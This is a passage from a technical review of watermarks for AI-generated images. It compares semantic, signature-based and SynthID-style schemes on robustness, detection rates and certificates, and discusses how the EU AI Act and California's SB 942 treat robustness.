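2. An encoder turns each picture into an embedding of 256 numbers. A set of M random planes divides the space of embeddings, and each plane contributes one bit of a code, depending on which side of it the embedding lies.
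3. A secret key assigns every possible code a score between 0 and 1. The provider releases the picture with the highest score, with a correction for pictures that share a code.

The detector recomputes the code and flags the picture if its score is high enough. Averaged over keys, the released pictures have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. The provider needs no access to the generator's internals, so the method also works with OpenAI's closed GPT Image service.

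Yossef and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees only the picture cannot tell which details the prompt asked for and which the model chose. An attacker who tries to change only the model's choices therefore risks changing the intended meaning. This conflicts with the first condition of Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker knows the prompt. Their argument may hold for a stranger who downloads the picture, but not for the person who requested it.

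The table shows retention, the share of initially detected pictures that the detector still found after an edit. The thresholds allowed a false positive rate of 20% on unedited pictures. The last column covers 80 small changes by an AI editing model, such as recolouring a minor object or changing the camera angle.

| Watermark | Appearance and compression | Geometric edits | AI edits |
|---|---|---|---|
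| 16 candidates, 8-bit code | 92.7% | 57.5% | 84.8% |
| 32 candidates, 12-bit code | 91.4% | 51.8% | 74.6% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 27.4% | 37.5% |

These figures overstate how well the semantic mark works for judging a single picture. At a false positive rate of 1%, the version with 32 candidates detected 13.8% of these pictures before the AI edits and 7.5% after them. Tree-Ring's detection rate fell much further, from 100% to 17.5%, but it still detected more than twice as many of the edited pictures.

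Part of this weakness is unavoidable. The released picture can be flagged only if at least one of the N candidates would be, so

detection rate ≤ N × false positive rate.

With 32 candidates for each released picture and a false positive rate of 1%, at most 32% of marked pictures can be detected. Detecting 90% at a false positive rate of 0.01% would take at least 9,000 candidates for each released picture. Yossef and colleagues therefore recommend judging several pictures from the same source together, such as those on one social media profile. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector recognised 97.3% of sets of five and 99.7% of sets of ten.

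The mark is designed to disappear when the content changes. After an AI model replaced the main subject, scene or action, the version with 32 candidates flagged 22% to 23% of marked pictures and 17% to 22% of unmarked ones. Losing the mark makes it harder for someone to edit a genuine output into something harmful and use the mark to blame the provider.

### How close the semantic scheme comes to a proof

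Yossef and colleagues prove that an edit preserves the whole code with probability

(1 − arccos(ρ) / π)^M,

where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For ρ = 0.985, the average similarity between compressed versions of the same picture in their tests, the probability is 80% with 4 planes and 51% with 12. The detector also checks some neighbouring codes, which helps it recover when an edit crosses a plane.

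This result is not a robustness certificate, because its probability is over the random draw of the planes, with the picture and the edit already fixed. Yossef and colleagues make the same point and warn against reading the result as a guarantee against deliberate attacks.

A true certificate in embedding distance is easy to derive once the planes are fixed. As with a linear detector, no bit can change until the embedding has moved at least as far as the nearest plane. With 12 random planes in 256 dimensions, that distance averages only about 0.006. A cosine similarity of 0.985 corresponds to a distance of about 0.17, so this certificate would rarely cover even ordinary compression. The provider could increase the margin by favouring candidates that lie far from every plane, but this would change the distribution of the released pictures. The certificate would also still depend on the encoder's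 similarity scores matching human judgement.

### Marks that anyone can check

Most detectors need a secret, so the public has to trust whoever runs them. Publishing the watermark string and the decoder would remove the need for that trust but make forgery easier. Fairoze and colleagues combine a watermark with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone can verify with the matching public key.

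They first describe a simple version that hides the signature in the lowest bit of each pixel value. It changes no value by more than one level, so the PSNR is at least 48 dB, but almost any edit destroys it. The robust version works as follows:

1. The provider computes the picture's embedding and signs it.
2. A post-hoc encoder hides both the embedding and the signature in the picture.
3. Anyone can decode them, verify the signature, and compare the signed embedding with the embedding of the picture in front of them.

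The last comparison also addresses mark copying, which noise-trained watermarks do not prevent. A mark copied onto an unrelated picture would carry the wrong embedding, and the provider does not have to keep the original to check.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that this construction works if its parts work, the watermark has room for the embedding and the signature, and the embedding tolerates the change that the encoder makes. The finished mark then survives the edits that both the watermark and the embedding tolerate, and its failure probability is at most about the sum of their failure probabilities. Robustness here means surviving ordinary edits with high probability, not resisting a worst-case attack.

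The post-hoc watermark TrustMark carries at most about 200 bits, too few for common signatures with standard security, which take between 384 and 3,072. An embedding of 768 numbers, stored at 8 bits each, would add 6,144 bits. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the watermark could instead carry a short reference to a database, but then nobody could check an image while the database was offline.

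They regard the embedding as the main barrier. A forger who makes an unrelated picture's embedding match a signed one can reuse the signature, and their tests show that current networks allow this. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), which is mainly about text, likewise describes the scheme as possible in principle but impractical without a more robust embedding.

A pixel certificate could strengthen part of this design, because the certified radii of Jiang and colleagues do not depend on secrecy and would still hold for a public detector. But a signature fails if a single bit is wrong, so 25 correct bits out of 30 would not be enough. The provider would have to certify every bit or add an error-correcting code, which makes the watermark longer. Preventing forgery would require a separate certificate for the embedding.

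With a public detector, an attacker can check whether each change outside the certified radius has removed the watermark. Fairoze and colleagues know of no scheme that prevents removal by someone with full access to the detector. They expect resistance to improve as watermarks and embeddings match human vision more closely. If both matched it perfectly, removing the mark would always visibly change the picture. That would stop someone who wants to keep a particular picture, but not the attacker described by Zhang and colleagues, who will accept any image that answers the prompt equally well.

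## What deployed systems and laws rely on

Google's SynthID-Image had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, but Gowal and colleagues report no robustness certificate for it. Google relies instead on testing the watermark against a long list of edits and limiting what attackers can learn about the detector. Published certified image watermarks are prototypes, and no provider appears to have deployed one. European and Californian rules on marking AI-generated images do not require proof of robustness.

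### How Google tests its watermark

SynthID-Image is a post-hoc watermark, meaning it is added after the image is generated, although Cao and colleagues describe SynthID as in-generation. Google wanted one watermark that would work on images from all its current and future generators. The published test results are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. It embeds 136 bits in a 512 × 512 image.

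Gowal and colleagues chose 30 edits that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app. They set the strengths so that human raters still judged the pictures to have reasonable quality and the same meaning. They then applied each edit to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, once at a random strength and once at the most severe strength in its range. Each watermark had a single detection threshold for all edits, set so that an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures were wrongly detected as marked after edits at the most severe strength. The table gives the share of marked pictures detected. WAM, an open model from Meta, had the second-highest overall scores.

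| Edits | SynthID-O, random | SynthID-O, most severe | WAM, random | WAM, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 81.29% | 84.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.38% |
| Spatial, such as rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
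| Combinations | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |
| All 30 | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |

Google ran this comparison itself, but SynthID-O's results cover far larger changes than any pixel certificate does. Its mark is also hard to see, and in a study with human raters it added fewer visible flaws than any other watermark tested.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is high for a large platform. A service that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would raise a million false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more marked pictures. Gowal and colleagues do not publish the threshold that Google uses. A test of 10,000 pictures also cannot confirm very low error rates, because even if it finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence.

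Gowal and colleagues tested on photographs because photorealistic images are the most likely source of misinformation. They warn that logos, pixel art and sparse drawings can be hard to mark invisibly or can leave the mark fragile, so detection rates for those images may be lower than for photographs.

### A statistical guarantee for the threshold

Gowal and colleagues reject the fair-coin formula for setting thresholds and favour conformal p-values, which compare a picture's score with those of held-out pictures. For n unmarked calibration pictures, the first p-value is

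ρ₀ = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A low ρ₀ is evidence that the picture carries a mark. A second p-value, ρ₁, counts the marked calibration pictures that score as low as the tested picture or lower, so a low ρ₁ is evidence against a mark. The false positive rate is at most α if the detector flags a picture only when ρ₀ is at or below α, and the miss rate is at most α if it calls a picture unmarked only when ρ₁ is at or below α. The detector can meet both limits at once if it is allowed to give no answer in unclear cases.

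With n unmarked calibration pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 pictures, and a rate of one in a million requires 999,999. A provider can add edited copies of the calibration pictures to cover those edits, but the guaranteed error rate then doubles from α to 2α. As with RAW, the guarantee holds only on average over pictures that resemble the calibration set.

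### Why a provider may prefer tests

Tests cover the edits that users make, such as cropping, compression and adding text. A certificate for small pixel changes covers almost none of these edits, and obtaining one reduces image quality and takes computing time.

Decoder updates are another obstacle, because Google can improve its decoder at any time but a certificate holds only for the version the provider certified. Recertifying ten billion pictures with 10,000 noisy copies each would take 10¹⁴ decoder runs, or about 144 processor-years at W-CR's speed. The provider would also need to have kept every marked picture.

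However, the "most severe" setting in these tests is not the worst case in a certificate's sense, because it is usually one end of the range and a milder edit may do more damage. In WAM's results, colour edits of random strength hid more marks than the most severe ones did. Gowal and colleagues also warn that a small rotation can degrade a neural network's performance more than a quarter turn.

An attacker who can choose the edit for each picture may also succeed more often than the averages suggest. At the most severe strengths, SynthID-O missed an average of 0.28% of marked pictures. If the 30 edits have equal weight in that average, their miss rates add up to 8.4%, so up to that share of pictures could have at least one edit on the list that hides the mark. The true share is at least 1.9%, because the combinations alone hid the mark in that many pictures on average. Gowal and colleagues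 mention that the worst result for each picture can be measured, but their tables give only averages.

### Secrecy as a different kind of protection

The certificates of Jiang and colleagues do not depend on secrecy. Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows less, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, under which the algorithms may be public but a key stays secret. For SynthID-Image, Google keeps more than a key secret by also controlling access to the encoder, the decoder and pairs of marked and unmarked images.

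Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove or forge a mark, copy the networks, extract secret keys or alter the hidden message. They regard perfect security as impossible and training against worst-case changes as "largely unsolved". They aim to make large-scale attacks impractical for outsiders, who can only query the detector. They test against attackers who know more than they expect real ones to know, and they train the encoder to tie each mark to its picture so that copied marks fail. Their published tables cover the 30 edits but give no success rates for deliberate attacks.

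How much secrecy remains depends on how a provider offers the system:

- If both networks stay inside the company, outsiders have neither the parameters nor matching pairs of pictures.
- If other companies can use the encoder as a service, they can mark their own pictures and so obtain such pairs.
- If the models are public, attackers can compute damaging changes directly. Gowal and colleagues call removal "particularly easy" in this case.

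Query limits can slow an attacker down. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the 2,000-query black-box attack that Jiang and colleagues tested would take 20 days, but an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts or training a substitute decoder.

Secrecy can hinder attacks of any size, including regeneration and other changes outside every certificate, but nobody can prove how long the decoder will stay secret. If it leaked, Google could update it but could not replace the marks in pictures already in circulation. A certificate would still hold within its radius, but an attacker who knew the decoder could look for a slightly larger change, so a provider that certifies its pictures still has reason to keep the decoder secret.

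### What European and Californian law require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. The marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" to the extent that current technology allows, and what counts as feasible depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, though an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker in *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*.

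The Act does not define "robust" by a number or a test. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. The Code is voluntary and had about 190 signatories at the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

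For most images, signatories must use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique currently meets all four requirements. The two together must withstand three groups of ordinary operations:

- changes made in place, such as noise, filtering, compression and screenshots;
- changes that move the content, such as mirroring, cropping, scaling and rotation;
- printing and scanning, or filming a screen.

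Signatories must also assess whichever copying, removal, regeneration and modification attacks are plausible for their content. The Code sets no maximum error rate and does not require a proof. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test their systems against "internal benchmarks and industry best practices", before release and regularly afterwards. Even where a provider must "prove" that an alternative technique is good enough, the required evidence is benchmark results or, for now, documented internal tests.

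The Code measures resistance to malicious behaviour by whether the system can detect tampering with a mark, a test that fits watermarks poorly. A digital signature that no longer matches its picture reveals tampering, but if an attack removes both the metadata and the watermark, nothing remains to reveal it. The miss rate after an attack is therefore the more useful figure.

The Code also limits how much secrecy a provider can keep. If the public may see a system's pictures, the public must have access to its detector. A provider may offer this access by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service. Published software gives attackers unlimited queries and possibly the decoder itself. An online service can limit queries from ordinary users, but it must give the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and several other groups free access with no limit on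 volume. Such wide access makes a certificate more valuable.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, requires large providers to include a hidden disclosure that is, to the extent technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". It does not specify a test, benchmark or proof. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

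### What a certified rate would tell a regulator

Suppose a provider reports a certified false negative rate of 2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. It tested 1,000 of its own 128 × 128 pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and 99.9% confidence per picture. A 2% rate means the proof succeeded for 980 of the pictures. Apart from the small chance of a false certificate, no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.25 can hide the watermarks in those pictures from the exact smoothed detector, whatever the attacker knows. For the other 20, an attack within that radius may or may not exist.

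If the provider drew the 1,000 pictures at random from its output, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 2.9% of all the provider's pictures lack this protection. Testing a list of attacks could not support this conclusion, because a new attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

But the radius is tiny. It covers a change of one grey level in about 4,060 of the 49,152 pixel values (8%). The table compares this radius with changes from the Code's list, using the estimates from earlier sections for pictures of this size.

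| Change | Typical ℓ2 length | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of one grey level | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| JPEG compression with an error of 30 dB | 7.0 | 28 |
| Rotation by one degree | 10 | 40 |
| Mirroring, if the two halves are unrelated | 78 | 310 |

The certified rate would therefore give the regulator almost no information about the ordinary operations that the Code names, and none about false alarms or forgery. A provider could improve the rate by lowering the detection threshold, so the regulator would also need the certified false positive rate at the same threshold. The regulator would also have to check that the smoothed detector is the one in use.

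For some operations on the Code's list, as with brightness shifts, a provider could check every file the operation can produce from a given picture. Checking mirroring takes one decoder run. Common JPEG software offers 100 quality settings and a few ways to store colour, so a full check would take a few hundred runs. Each result would hold only for that software and for one edit at a time. A regulator could ask for the share of pictures that pass all these checks, along with test results for edits that have too many possible outcomes to check.
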